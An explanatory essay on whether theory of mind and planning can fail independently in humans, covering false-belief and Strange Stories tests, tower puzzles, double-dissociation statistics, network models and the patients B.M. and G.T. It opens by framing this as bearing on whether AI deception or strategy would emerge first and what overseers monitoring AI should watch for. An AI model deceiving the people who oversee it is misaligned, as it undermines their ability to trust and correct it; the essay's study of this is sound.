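# Theory of mind and planning in humans: evidence that each can fail alone, and what it implies for deception and strategy in AI

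## What are theory of mind and planning, and how are they tested?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to people and use these to predict their behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Planning is the ability to choose and order steps toward a goal, both before and while acting. Everyday activities, such as organising a surprise party, often require both abilities, so casual observation doesn't reveal whether either can exist without the other. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tried to find out by testing young children, autistic people and patients with brain damage.

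The answer may also matter for artificial intelligence. Deception involves producing false beliefs in someone else, while strategy involves pursuing a goal through many steps against obstacles or opponents. If understanding minds and planning ahead are different abilities, an AI system might be able to deceive before it can strategize, or the reverse. If one ability depends on the other, the dependent one cannot appear first, so people monitoring AI systems would know which to look for first. Whether findings about people apply to machines is a separate question, and there is little point in asking it until the human evidence is clear.

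### Planning as one executive function among several

Planning is one of the control processes that psychologists call executive function, though researchers don't fully agree on which processes the term covers. Phillips, Lawrie and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Adult Ageing and Culture on the Tower of London*, name memory updating, shifting and inhibition, and treat planning as a further skill in the same domain. Putko (2009), in *Links between Theory of Mind and Executive Function*, lists inhibitory control, working memory, cognitive flexibility and planning. Inhibition means holding back a habitual or tempting response. Working memory keeps information available while a person uses and updates it. Shifting, or cognitive flexibility, means dropping one rule and taking up another. Planning probably draws on all of these, since a planner has to order the steps, carry them out, keep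 track of progress and cope with surprises.

A study that tested "executive function" may therefore not have measured planning. In *Dissociation between ‘theory of mind’ and executive functions in a patient*, Fine, Lumsden and Blair (2001) used an unusually wide battery of sixteen executive tests. Six measured inhibition, five measured what they call executive memory (mostly shifting between rules), and only five required the patient to create and maintain a plan without outside cues. This sorting is rough, as Fine and colleagues concede, because most of the tests call on several functions at once.

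Many studies of executive function don't test planning. Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, measured executive function in children with two tasks. In one, the child sorts pictures of big red cars and little yellow cars into two boxes, first by colour and then, in a new game, by size, which sends every card to the opposite box. In the other, the child presses a switch when a yellow square appears and does nothing when a red one appears. A child could do both perfectly without thinking two steps ahead. Such results are evidence about rule-switching and inhibition, but they bear on planning only if planning behaves like other executive functions, which is part of what is in dispute.

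### Tests of theory of mind

The standard measure of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised it in 1983, and the best-known version uses two dolls. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to another hiding place. The tester then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still thinks the marble is there. Her belief differs from the truth, so a child who just reports where the marble is gets it wrong. Testers also ask what happened in the story, to identify children who have merely forgotten it. Typically developing children begin to pass at about four.

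Failure is harder to interpret than success because the task may demand more than an understanding of belief. Perner and colleagues suggest that the child may also have to stop the marble's real location from dominating their thinking, pull their attention away from the object that everyone in the story wants, and suppress the usually sound prediction that people look for things where they are. These demands all seem to involve inhibition, so a child with weak inhibition might understand that Sally is mistaken and still point to the wrong place. Showing the child where the mistaken character looks and asking why she looks there should remove most of the temptation to name the real location. Perner and colleagues found that scores on this version correlated with card sorting as strongly as scores on the ordinary version did (0.65 for each in their first experiment), so that particular kind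 of inhibition probably doesn't explain the whole link.

In second-order false-belief tasks, the participant has to work out what one person believes about another person's belief. In the Ice Cream Van story, John and Mary meet an ice-cream seller in the park, and Mary goes home to fetch money. The seller then tells John that he is moving to the church. On his way there he meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know this. John later hears that Mary has gone to buy an ice cream, and the participant is asked where he thinks she has gone. The correct answer is the park, because John wrongly believes that Mary still thinks the seller is there. Fine and colleagues note that children usually pass the first- and second-order tests between the ages of four and eight, so an adult who fails has a serious problem, but one who passes could still have a milder one.

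In *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, Happé (1994) aimed to create a test that was harder and closer to ordinary conversation. Some autistic people passed even second-order tasks but still struggled socially, and one suspicion was that they were solving the tasks without reasoning about minds. Her Strange Stories are 24 short vignettes, two for each of twelve types, and most are about a character who says something that isn't literally true. In one story, Anna breaks a vase and lies to her mother that the dog did it. In another, Peter dislikes his aunt's new hat and tells a white lie to spare her feelings. The tester asks whether what the character said was true, rereading the story if necessary until the participant has understood it, and then asks why the character said it. The story stays in view throughout, so participants don't have to rely much on memory. "Anna was just joking" counts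 as wrong because that motive doesn't fit the story. Six control stories involve physical causes instead, such as a power cut that leaves a meal undercooked.

The bluff stories are the most intricate. Fine and colleagues print one in which Simon, who always lies, has hidden his brother Jim's ping-pong bat either in the cupboard or under the bed. Jim asks where it is, and Simon says that it is under the bed. Participants are asked where Jim will look and why. The answer "In the cupboard, because Jim knows that Simon lies" explains Jim's choice by what he knows. But a participant can also choose the cupboard by the rule that the bat is wherever Simon says it isn't, without thinking about anyone's mind. The scorers therefore mark the type of explanation separately from its correctness. Happé does the same, though she also accepts physical explanations as correct where they fit. If a boy calls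 a dog an elephant, for example, a participant may say that he is joking or that the dog is big.

*What does the Strange Stories test measure* (2023) cites recent analyses that cast doubt on how well the Strange Stories agree with other tests of theory of mind. In its own data, from 210 Pakistani and 46 British children, performance differed between the four most widely used story types (misunderstanding, persuasion, white lies and double bluff), and a single total score may hide those differences.

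The faux pas test measures whether people understand social blunders. The participant hears a story in which someone says something awkward without realising it. For example, a visitor tells her friend that the bedroom curtains are horrible, when the friend has just bought them. The tester asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, who it was, why it was a mistake, and whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. Other stories contain no blunder, so a participant can't pass by always saying yes. To pass, participants must recognise both that the visitor didn't know and that the friend will be hurt. People can fail at either, and it's not possible to tell from a low score alone which one gave them trouble.

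### Tests of planning

According to *Tower of London Task (ToL)*, a page from Millisecond, which sells computerised psychological tests, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas invented the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 1883. Three discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for moving the stack from peg A to peg C is as follows, with the discs on each peg listed from the bottom up.

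| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | large, medium, small | empty | empty |
| 1 | large, medium | empty | small |
| 2 | large | medium | small |
| 3 | large | medium, small | empty |
| 4 | empty | medium, small | large |
| 5 | small | medium | large |
| 6 | small | empty | large, medium |
| 7 | empty | empty | large, medium, small |

No solution is shorter. The large disc can't reach peg C until both smaller discs are on peg B, which takes three moves. Moving the large disc takes one move, and moving the smaller two onto it takes three more. If $T(n)$ is the minimum number of moves for $n$ discs, then $T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1$ with $T(1) = 1$, which gives $T(n) = 2^n - 1$. For three discs that is $2^3 - 1 = 7$.

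This needs look-ahead because the best first move depends on later ones. The small disc can go to B or to C, and the way to choose is to reason backwards. C has to be empty before the large disc can move there, so the medium disc has to go to B. To leave B free for it, the best opening is to move the small disc to C, even though C must be clear three moves later.

A player who just tries to get discs onto the target peg, C, might move the small disc to B, the medium disc to C, and then the small disc on top of it. Two of the three discs are now on C, but seven moves remain, as many as at the start, because both discs have to come off before the large one can move there. A player on the shortest route has nothing on C after three moves and needs only four more. The number of discs on the target peg is therefore a misleading measure of progress here, but a player who doesn't look ahead has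 little else to go on.

On the shortest route, the small disc moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same cycle (A to C, C to B, B to A), and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't touch the small disc. Someone who has learned this pattern can solve the puzzle without looking ahead, much as someone can find Jim's ping-pong bat by reversing whatever Simon says, so familiarity with the puzzle can be mistaken for planning.

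Tim Shallice adapted the puzzle in 1982 to study planning problems in patients with damage to the frontal lobes, and named his version the Tower of London. It has three balls of different colours and three pegs of different lengths, which hold one, two and three balls. The participant sees a picture of a goal arrangement and has to copy it in a set number of moves, moving one ball at a time and without placing any ball off the pegs. Testers can vary the start and goal to create many problems of graded difficulty. Phillips and colleagues used twelve problems and gave three points for solving one at the first attempt, two at the second, one at the third and none after that, for a maximum of 36. They also recorded how long each person thought before the first move and how long the moves themselves took, which roughly separates advance planning from carrying out the plan.

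A low tower score may reflect weak working memory rather than poor planning, because the participant has to hold a sequence of imagined moves in mind. Phillips and colleagues tested 191 British and Malaysian adults and found that working memory accounted for the lower accuracy of older people in the Malaysian group, but only at low and medium levels of education. Other studies they review traced success on the task to fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) and found no contribution from working memory. A tower score is therefore not a pure measure of planning, just as a false-belief score is not a pure measure of theory of mind.

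The Six Elements and Zoo Map tests, from a battery that Barbara Wilson and colleagues published in 1996, are closer to daily life. In the usual version of Six Elements, participants have ten minutes for three kinds of work (dictation, sums and naming pictures), each in two parts. They must attempt something from all six parts and may not do the two parts of one kind back to back. None of the work is difficult, but there isn't enough time to finish it all. To score well, participants must divide up the ten minutes and remember to switch tasks without a reminder.

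In the Zoo Map test, participants draw a route that visits a list of places, starts at the entrance, ends at the picnic area and uses certain paths only once. They do this twice. The first time they have to work out a suitable order themselves, and the second time the instructions give them one. Someone who fails the first version but passes the second can evidently read the map and follow the rules, so the difficulty is probably in making the plan. The Six Elements test depends less on looking ahead and more on keeping an intention in mind, and a person who does poorly on one test may not do poorly on the other.

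### Three accounts of how the abilities relate

In young children, scores on theory-of-mind tasks and executive tasks rise together. Perner and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found an average effect size of 1.08, which is large by convention. Psychologists have offered three broad kinds of explanation for this link.

James Russell holds that theory of mind needs executive function. In his view, children gain a basic awareness of themselves as agents by monitoring their own actions and acting at will, and they need this awareness before they can properly grasp mental concepts such as belief. Putko recounts that Russell changed the details of his account in 2002 in response to evidence that autistic people monitor their actions normally. Russell suggested that their difficulty with theory of mind might instead come from trouble holding arbitrary rules in mind and shifting between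 them.

Josef Perner argues the reverse, that executive function depends on theory of mind. In his view, people have to represent their own intentions to plan, and to override a habit they have to represent that the habit will make them do the wrong thing. Both are thoughts about mental states, so a person with a poor theory of mind should have executive problems too. The argument seems stronger for habits than for plans, because it isn't obvious that someone solving the Tower of Hanoi has to think about their intentions rather than just the discs.

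The remaining view is that the two abilities draw on shared resources. Sally Ozonoff and colleagues proposed in 1991 that the same brain region serves both. Douglas Frye and colleagues proposed that both use a form of reasoning in which one condition is nested inside another, as in the card-sorting rule "if we are playing the colour game, then if the card is red, it goes here". The false-belief task has a similar structure, since the right answer to "where will someone look for the marble?" depends on whose perspective is being considered. Perner and colleagues object that, on this analysis, the false-belief task has a simpler structure than card sorting and should be easier, but the children in their study found the two about equally hard.

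Each account rules out a different kind of patient, which is why single cases carry so much weight in this debate.

| Account | Patient who should not exist | Patient who could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind needs executive function (Russell) | good theory of mind, poor executive function | poor theory of mind, good executive function |
| Executive function needs theory of mind (Perner) | poor theory of mind, good executive function | good theory of mind, poor executive function |
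| Both draw on the same resource | anyone with one ability intact and the other poor | someone with both intact or both poor |

The last row applies only to the strong version, in which the two abilities use the same resource. Putko distinguishes a weaker version, in which they depend on separate but closely related brain structures. Damage would then often affect both abilities, but either could survive alone, so the weak version doesn't rule out any pattern of impairment.

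The age at which someone loses executive function may affect whether their case can test Russell's account. Putko takes from the psychologist Louis Moses a distinction between needing executive function to acquire the concept of belief and needing it to use that concept in a test. If executive function is needed only for acquisition, an adult who loses it after a stroke might keep an intact theory of mind, and only damage early in life could count against the account. If it is needed for use, the adult should fail the test as well. Studies of which ability comes first in typically developing children bear on acquisition more directly than studies of adult patients do.

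All three accounts concern executive function in general, but some cover planning more explicitly than others. Perner names planning, so a person with a very poor theory of mind who plans normally is a direct problem for his account. Russell's position is less clear. Fine and colleagues connect his earlier work with creating and monitoring goal-directed behaviour, which they think Six Elements, Zoo Map and the Tower of London measure. His later version rests on holding and shifting rules, so a patient who fails the Tower of London but switches rules easily would hardly count against it.

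## What would show that the two abilities are independent?

One patient who fails planning tests but passes theory-of-mind tests isn't enough to show that the two abilities are separate. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why in 1955, using the example of damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, which makes it hard to tell visual patterns apart. If people with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may serve vision in particular, or they may serve both senses, with vision being easier to disrupt. Teuber's solution, which Martin Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010), was to look for damage elsewhere in the brain that impairs touch and spares vision. Teuber called the two opposite cases together a double dissociation.

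Psychologists now use the same reasoning about abilities without asking where in the brain they are. An early success concerned memory. In the 1960s, most theorists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient H.M., who had lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, could repeat six digits but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. This fitted the theory, because the surgery might have removed something that only long-term memory needs. But the theory couldn't explain patient K.F., who after a severe head injury could recall only the first of two digits, yet committed new material to long-term memory normally. Tim Shallice, who studied K.F. with Elizabeth Warrington, later wrote that when she first described the case, he told her it was "theoretically impossible". Russell and Perner each claim that one ability needs the other,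 so a patient like K.F., with the supposedly necessary ability impaired and the other intact, could refute either claim.

### When one test is just harder

Suppose that theory of mind and planning draw on a single resource, and that brain damage reduces it. Suppose also that a person needs half the normal amount for full marks on the theory-of-mind test, and all of it for full marks on the planning test. These invented scores, out of 20, follow from those assumptions.

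| Resource left | Theory of mind | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 25% | 10 | 5 |

The patient with half the resource left has a perfect theory-of-mind score and a poor planning score. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the injury had damaged a separate planning ability, although in this example there isn't one. In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, Shallice counts such differences in resources among the artefacts that can mislead researchers. Elsewhere, he gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this difference isn't evidence that common and rare words have separate systems. Similarly, when an adult passes the Sally and Anne task, which most five-year-olds can do, but fails a difficult tower problem, the reason may be that the tower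 problem is harder.

Now suppose another patient scores 20 on planning and 10 on theory of mind. Full marks on planning require the whole resource, and anyone with the whole resource would also get full marks on theory of mind. We could explain this patient by assuming that the theory-of-mind test is harder, but then we couldn't explain the earlier patient, so a difference in difficulty can't account for both.

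Shallice showed that two patients' scores have to cross over to rule out a single resource behind both abilities. Patient A must clearly beat patient B on one test, and B must clearly beat A on the other. As long as having more of the resource never lowers a score, a single resource can't produce this pattern, because whoever has more of it will do at least as well on both tests. It isn't enough for each patient to do best on a different test. Suppose that theory of mind withstands mild damage and then collapses, while planning declines steadily. Patient A, with 60% of the resource left, might score 18 on theory of mind and 12 on planning, while patient B, with 30% left, might score 2 and 6. A does best on theory of mind and B does best on planning, but A beats B on both tests, and a single resource can explain all four scores.

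### Comparing one patient with a small control group

Researchers decide whether a patient's score is abnormal by comparing it with the scores of healthy people, often fewer than twenty of them. A common method is to count how many standard deviations the patient falls below the control group's average and look the result up in a normal distribution. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, object that this treats the average and standard deviation of a small group as if they were exact values for the whole population. A test that Crawford and Garthwaite published in 2002 allows for the uncertainty:

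$$t = \frac{x - m}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

Here $x$ is the patient's score, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, and $n$ is the number of controls. The square root combines the variance among healthy individuals, $s^2$, with the variance of the estimated control mean, $s^2/n$, which add up to $s^2(n+1)/n$. The researcher then compares $t$ with a t-distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution because $s$ is also an estimate.

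The correction matters most for very small control groups. At the usual 5% level (one-tailed), the older method counts a score as abnormally low if it is at least 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, regardless of the number of controls. The corrected test raises that threshold to 1.81 with 16 controls and 2.34 with five.

Bird, Castelli and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'*, used this test on G.T., a stroke patient with poor planning. She recognised 8 of the 10 blunders in a faux pas test, and 16 controls averaged 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1. This gives

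$$t = \frac{8 - 9.5}{1 \times \sqrt{17/16}} = \frac{-1.5}{1.031} \approx -1.46$$

with 15 degrees of freedom. The corresponding probability is 0.08, so roughly one healthy person in twelve would do as badly, and the score isn't significantly low.

This doesn't prove that her ability to recognise a faux pas was intact. If she had missed one more, $t$ would have been about −2.43, well past the cut-off of −1.75. The test also misses many real losses. If an injury lowered everyone's score by 1.5 control standard deviations and scores were normally distributed, researchers using 16 controls would find a significant impairment in only about four injured people out of ten. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion might bias the study towards finding nothing wrong. Such caution usually keeps researchers from claiming too much, but here it makes it easier to claim that an ability survived.

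A patient could score in the middle of the normal range and still have lost some ability. Someone who was exceptionally perceptive before a stroke could now be average, and researchers rarely have earlier scores for comparison. A test on which most healthy people get nearly everything right can't detect a mild loss. A patient might also reach the right answers by a new method, such as a memorised rule about what people find rude. Normal scores on several demanding tests are much better evidence that the ability is intact than a normal score on one.

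Researchers also need to show that the patient's two scores really differ. With a cut-off of −1.75, a patient with $t = -1.7$ on theory of mind and $t = -1.8$ on planning would count as normal on theory of mind and impaired on planning, though the scores are nearly the same. Crawford and colleagues therefore require a statistically significant difference between the two scores. When they simulated healthy people taking the tests, their criteria rarely identified a dissociation by mistake.

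### Three kinds of independence

If researchers found convincing patients of both types, they would show that theory of mind and planning are separable in use, meaning that a mature mind can exercise either without the other. The abilities might still not be statistically independent, because people who are better at one could also tend to be better at the other. Similarly, a person who loses the sight of one eye can still see with the other, but people who are short-sighted in one eye are usually short-sighted in both.

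The correlations that Perner and colleagues found between children's false-belief and card-sorting scores are therefore compatible with separability. But a correlation near zero in healthy adults wouldn't establish it. Both abilities might depend on a shared resource that every healthy adult has more than enough of. Differences between adults' scores would then come from other causes, and the dependence would show only in people who had lost most of the resource.

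Even if two abilities can be used separately, they may not be independent in acquisition, because a person may have to acquire one before they can acquire the other. Beethoven kept composing after he lost his hearing, but he could hardly have learned to compose without it. Davies makes a similar point about a model of reading aloud in which one route from print to speech goes through the meanings of words and another bypasses them. If the route through meaning handles irregular words like "pint" well during learning, the other route may never come to handle them. A mature reader could then use either route, but which words the second route can handle would depend on how the first worked during learning.

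Even a perfect double dissociation in adult patients couldn't settle whether an AI system could develop one ability before the other, because that question is about how the abilities are acquired.

### Double dissociations without modules

Psychologists have often gone further and concluded from double dissociations that the mind contains separate modules for the two tasks. A module is a component that works, and can break down, somewhat independently of the rest. David Plaut challenged this inference in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), using an artificial neural network that he and Shallice had built to read words through their meanings.

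Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a network that learned 40 words. It represented each word's meaning as a pattern across 98 features, and concrete words had more of these features than abstract words. One set of connections led from the letters to a rough version of the meaning, and another ran to and from "clean-up" units that refined it. Removing 20% of a set of connections on the path from the letters severely impaired abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

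No part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words. Because concrete words have richer meanings, they relied more on the clean-up units. Damage to the first stage therefore impaired them less than abstract words, while damage to the clean-up units impaired them more. Real patients show comparable differences. One read 55% of abstract words correctly but 36% of concrete ones, and another read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. The network shows how such opposite patterns could arise without separate systems for the two types of word.

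Damage could impair mainly theory of mind or mainly planning even if neither ability has a module of its own. Suppose both need inhibition and working memory, but false-belief stories need more inhibition and tower problems need more working memory. Partial damage to inhibition would then mainly affect theory of mind, while partial damage to working memory would mainly affect planning.

In Plaut's network, the two kinds of damage were at least in different places. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried a simpler network without the intermediate layers. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed connections at random to simulate 100 patients. Damage between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage within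 the meaning layer almost always hurt concrete words more. The criterion was loose, because a copy counted as a dissociation if its errors were larger for one type of word, even when it was bad at both.

Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that some apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. If random damage affects a single mechanism in slightly different ways, a few cases will be extreme in each direction. Davies reports that Plunkett and Bandelow later tested this idea by training a network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaging it at random 13,720 times, removing 1% of the connections each time. By their strictest criterion, 126 of the damaged networks had lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and only one had the opposite pattern.

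John Dunn and Kim Kirsner discussed a more abstract problem in 1988 and again in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). The argument from crossing scores assumes that more of a resource never makes performance worse, but raising the level of a single process could help one task and harm the other. Healthy people would have an intermediate level, while one patient could have too much and another too little. This is plausible, since Davies describes a network in which changing a single setting in opposite directions produced opposite impairments.

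Kadlec and van Rooij credit Dunn and Kirsner with identifying a stronger pattern, reversed association, that does imply at least two processes. In a reversed association, the two scores rise and fall together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. The dial example would show this pattern if it included a patient who is bad at both tasks, because no position of the dial fits all four people. But the additional process could be something as general as alertness, so even this pattern doesn't show that each task has its own process.

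Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What do double dissociations prove?*, object that inferring separate abilities from double dissociations assumes modularity. They argue that researchers have no agreed criteria for a "pure" case, so rival theories just lead them to search for purer cases. Patients who fail both tests make this objection more pressing, since a believer in modules can always attribute the joint failure to damage in neighbouring areas.

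### How much of the inference survives

Bullinaria attributes some of the double dissociations in the network studies to the networks' small size. In a small network, each unit can matter so much that losing a few at random produces impairments in almost any direction. When he and Nick Chater used larger networks, the apparent double dissociations disappeared and only single ones remained. He estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or hundreds of times as many units in the middle layer as the task requires. Malharin and colleagues' network was small too, which might explain some of its reversals. But Bullinaria also found that even a large network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation if one set of items is irregular but common and the other is regular but rare.

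He doesn't think size explains Plaut's result. The two damaged places contributed differently to the two types of word, and he sees the disagreement as mostly about whether to call those places modules. This seems right, but if a module can be something that both tasks use in different proportions, a double dissociation doesn't show that either task has a module to itself.

Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociations to be proof. Like other scientists, they ask which theory explains the evidence best, and a double dissociation can favour separate systems without ruling out a shared one. If $T_2$ is the theory that there are two systems, $T_1$ the theory that there is one, and $D$ the double dissociation, Bayes' theorem gives

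$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before seeing the patients, and the one before it is how far the patients should shift those odds. In Davies's made-up example, a pair of patients with one shared system has a 0.001 chance of forming a double dissociation. With two systems in separate places, the chance is 0.1 if the patients' injuries are in different places and zero if they are in the same place, so it averages 0.05. Davies also allows a 50% chance that the two systems are spread across the whole brain, in which case the chance is again 0.001. The probability under $T_2$ is therefore $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0255$, which makes the double dissociation 25.5 times as likely with two systems as with one. Knowing that the injuries were in different places raises this to 50.5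 times.

On this approach, patients who fail both tests can count against separate systems if they are more common than we would expect from damage to neighbouring brain areas. The relative frequency of the two dissociations also matters. Plunkett and Bandelow found a ratio of 126 to 1 with a single system, and they suggest that damage to two systems should produce a more even balance.

The argument is weakest in estimating the probabilities for real people. From the damaged networks, Davies calculates that a random pair would form a double dissociation only about 1.3 times in a million. But researchers look for striking cases to publish rather than picking patients at random, so flukes are likely to be far more common among published cases than among patients in general.

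The criticisms weaken claims about modules more than the claim that either ability can fail alone. Plaut's damaged networks did read one type of word better than the other, and he disputed only the explanation. Similarly, someone who understands other people's mistaken beliefs but can't plan a simple errand has one ability without the other, however the brain produces them. The more extreme the contrast, the harder it is to explain by saying that both abilities use the same components in different proportions, because losing a component completely would harm both.

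Easy tests and lucky scores remain a problem even for this modest claim. The most convincing evidence would be a pair of patients with opposite impairments, each given several tests of both abilities that healthy adults find difficult. One patient would score clearly better than the other on theory of mind and clearly worse on planning.

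## Can brain damage remove one ability and leave the other?

Two patients together come close to showing that brain damage can remove either ability and leave the other. B.M., whom Fine and colleagues tested over 20 months, did well on every planning test but often couldn't work out what other people were thinking. G.T., whose faux pas score served as the worked example for Crawford's test, couldn't divide ten minutes between six easy tasks but explained bluffs and white lies without a mistake. Neither case is as clear-cut as it first looks, and the evidence for G.T.'s planning problem is weaker than the evidence for B.M.'s difficulty understanding what others think.

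### B.M.: a poor theory of mind with normal planning

B.M. was a 32-year-old former caterer. Police arrested him in 1994, and after his conviction for murder and rape he lived in a secure psychiatric hospital. A psychiatrist who saw him before the trial diagnosed schizophrenia because of his delusions and disordered thinking. Another later confirmed a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism without delayed language. B.M. spent most of his time in his room, never made phone calls and didn't want visitors. His mother recalled that as a child he had preferred to be alone and rarely played imaginatively.

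A brain scan showed an abnormality in B.M.'s left amygdala, one of a pair of small structures deep in the temporal lobes that help people process emotion. It looked like a tumour that he had had for many years, perhaps since before birth. His frontal lobes looked normal, and his IQ was 103, close to the average of 100.

Fine and colleagues gave him ten tests of theory of mind. He passed both first-order false-belief tests but failed all three second-order ones, including the Ice Cream Van story. He answered every control question correctly, so he had understood and remembered the stories. The remaining tests included comparison items that didn't require thinking about minds, and he did well on those.

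| Test | B.M. | Controls' mean | Controls' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons about mental states | 1/10 | 5.8 | 4–8 |
| Cartoons about physical events | 9/10 | 8.3 | 6–10 |
| Strange Stories | 17/24 | 22.6 | 19–24 |
| Physical control stories | 6/8 | 6.5 | 5–8 |
| Sarcasm | 5/24 | 22.3 | 18–24 |
| Metaphor | 23/24 | 23.8 | 23–24 |

The contrast between sarcasm and metaphor is the most informative. "You're looking smart tonight, Frank" makes sense as a compliment, so a listener can only recognise the sarcasm by realising that the speaker thinks Frank looks scruffy. "You're a little computer" can't be literally true of a person, and the words themselves suggest someone who is good at maths. Both kinds of remark appeared in the same stories. B.M. explained nearly all the metaphors, so a general difficulty with figurative language can't account for his errors on sarcasm, which were all literal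 interpretations.

Fine and colleagues judged B.M.'s scores on these tests against the range of scores from 13 healthy male controls. That is a loose standard with so few people, but most of his low scores would meet a stricter one. He scored more than eight standard deviations below the controls' mean on sarcasm and more than three below it on the Strange Stories. The exception is a second set of cartoons, where he explained 6 of 21 jokes about mental states and the controls averaged 10.7. Even if all 13 controls took that test, Crawford's formula gives $t \approx -1.46$, which isn't significantly low. A second set of stories did confirm the problem, as B.M. scored 20 out of 24 and the controls averaged 23.3.

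B.M. still seems to have known that beliefs and motives explain what people say, but he often couldn't work out which belief or motive was involved. On the first set of stories, he mentioned a mental state in 13 of his 17 correct explanations (76%), and the controls did so in about 75% of theirs. On the second set, the figures were 80% for him and 90% for the controls. He gave fewer mental-state explanations than the controls mainly because he got fewer stories right.

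His executive function was normal on all sixteen tests. Five of them required planning, and on four of those he scored above the healthy controls' average. He got 4 out of 4 on Six Elements and 3 out of 4 on Zoo Map. He also got 4 out of 4 on Key Search, in which participants draw the path they would walk to find lost keys in a field, and on Action Program, which involves getting a cork out of a tube. On the Tower of London he scored 25, slightly below the controls' mean of 26.6 but well within their range of 21 to 31. In a card-sorting test that required changing rules, he never kept using an old rule by mistake, while the controls averaged 2.8 such errors.

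### How much B.M. can prove

Schizophrenia often impairs theory of mind, and B.M. was taking an antipsychotic and procyclidine when Fine and colleagues tested him. His symptoms were mostly mild by then, though he remained emotionally withdrawn. If his illness or medication had slowed his thinking generally, it should have affected at least some of the sixteen executive tests too. He might also have failed on purpose, given where he was. But he would have had to recognize which remarks were sarcastic to get them wrong deliberately, and his answers on a personality questionnaire made him look healthier than he probably was.

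Fine and colleagues couldn't establish what caused his difficulty. It might have been the abnormality in his amygdala, damage that the scan missed, or, as a reviewer of their paper suggested, his isolation as a child. His planning was normal whichever it was, so the cause hardly matters if the question is just whether an adult can plan well despite a poor theory of mind.

The age at which B.M.'s theory of mind became impaired affects what his case can show about how people acquire the two abilities. If schizophrenia damaged his theory of mind when he was an adult, he could have relied on a normal one while learning to plan. His clinicians concluded from his records that he had Asperger's syndrome before he developed schizophrenia, but Fine and colleagues report no childhood test of his understanding of false beliefs.

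A larger study makes an early origin more plausible. *The impact of early and late damage to the human amygdala* (Shaw, Lawrence and colleagues, 2004) compared 15 people whose amygdala damage dated from birth or early childhood with 11 who had lost a healthy amygdala in surgery as adults. Most of the people with early damage probably had the same type of tumour as B.M. They did worse than healthy people and other patients on difficult tests, such as recognising irony and tactless remarks, even after the researchers adjusted for executive function, but the people who had surgery as adults did not. This suggests that the amygdala helps people to develop a theory of mind but isn't needed once they have one. However, the tests of executive function covered inhibition and finding and changing rules, so they don't show whether the people with early damage could plan as well as B.M.

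The more serious limitation is that B.M. passed the first-order tests, such as the Sally and Anne test. Perner argues that people have to represent their own intentions in order to plan. Fine and colleagues reply that B.M., who failed three out of five false-belief tests, should then have had executive problems, and he had none. But knowing what you intend to do is surely easier than tracking what John thinks Mary thinks. A person who can pass the Sally and Anne test may have all the theory of mind that planning needs, if it needs any. B.M.'s case is therefore good evidence that planning doesn't get worse in step with theory of mind, but it doesn't show that someone with no theory of mind could plan. Showing that would require someone who fails the Sally and Anne test and still plans normally.

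### G.T.: poor planning with a good theory of mind

G.T. was a 62-year-old retired teacher whose stroke had destroyed much of the medial frontal lobes, the inner surfaces where the left and right halves of the brain face each other. Bird and colleagues, who studied her, knew of only 13 earlier reports of strokes that had damaged this region on both sides. Brain-imaging studies had repeatedly found activity there when healthy people thought about other minds. If people need the region for theory of mind, G.T. should have lost much of hers.

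In hospital she repeatedly walked off the ward because she was bored, and she often said she thought she was in a school. After she went home, her husband noticed lasting problems only with her memory and planning. For instance, she sometimes cooked for the whole family although the children had all moved out. This could just as easily be a failure of memory as of planning.

Her result on Six Elements is more informative. She spent more than eight of the ten minutes naming pictures and attempted only two of the six parts, scoring 1 out of 4. An occupational therapist had noticed her failing to switch tasks in a similar way outside the testing room. She also scored 1 out of 4 on Zoo Map.

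Yet G.T. did well on several standard tests of executive function. She completed all six categories in a card-sorting test and scored 4 out of 4 on Rule Shift, another test of changing rules. She was average on the Stroop test, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Participants don't have to decide for themselves what to do next in any of these tests.

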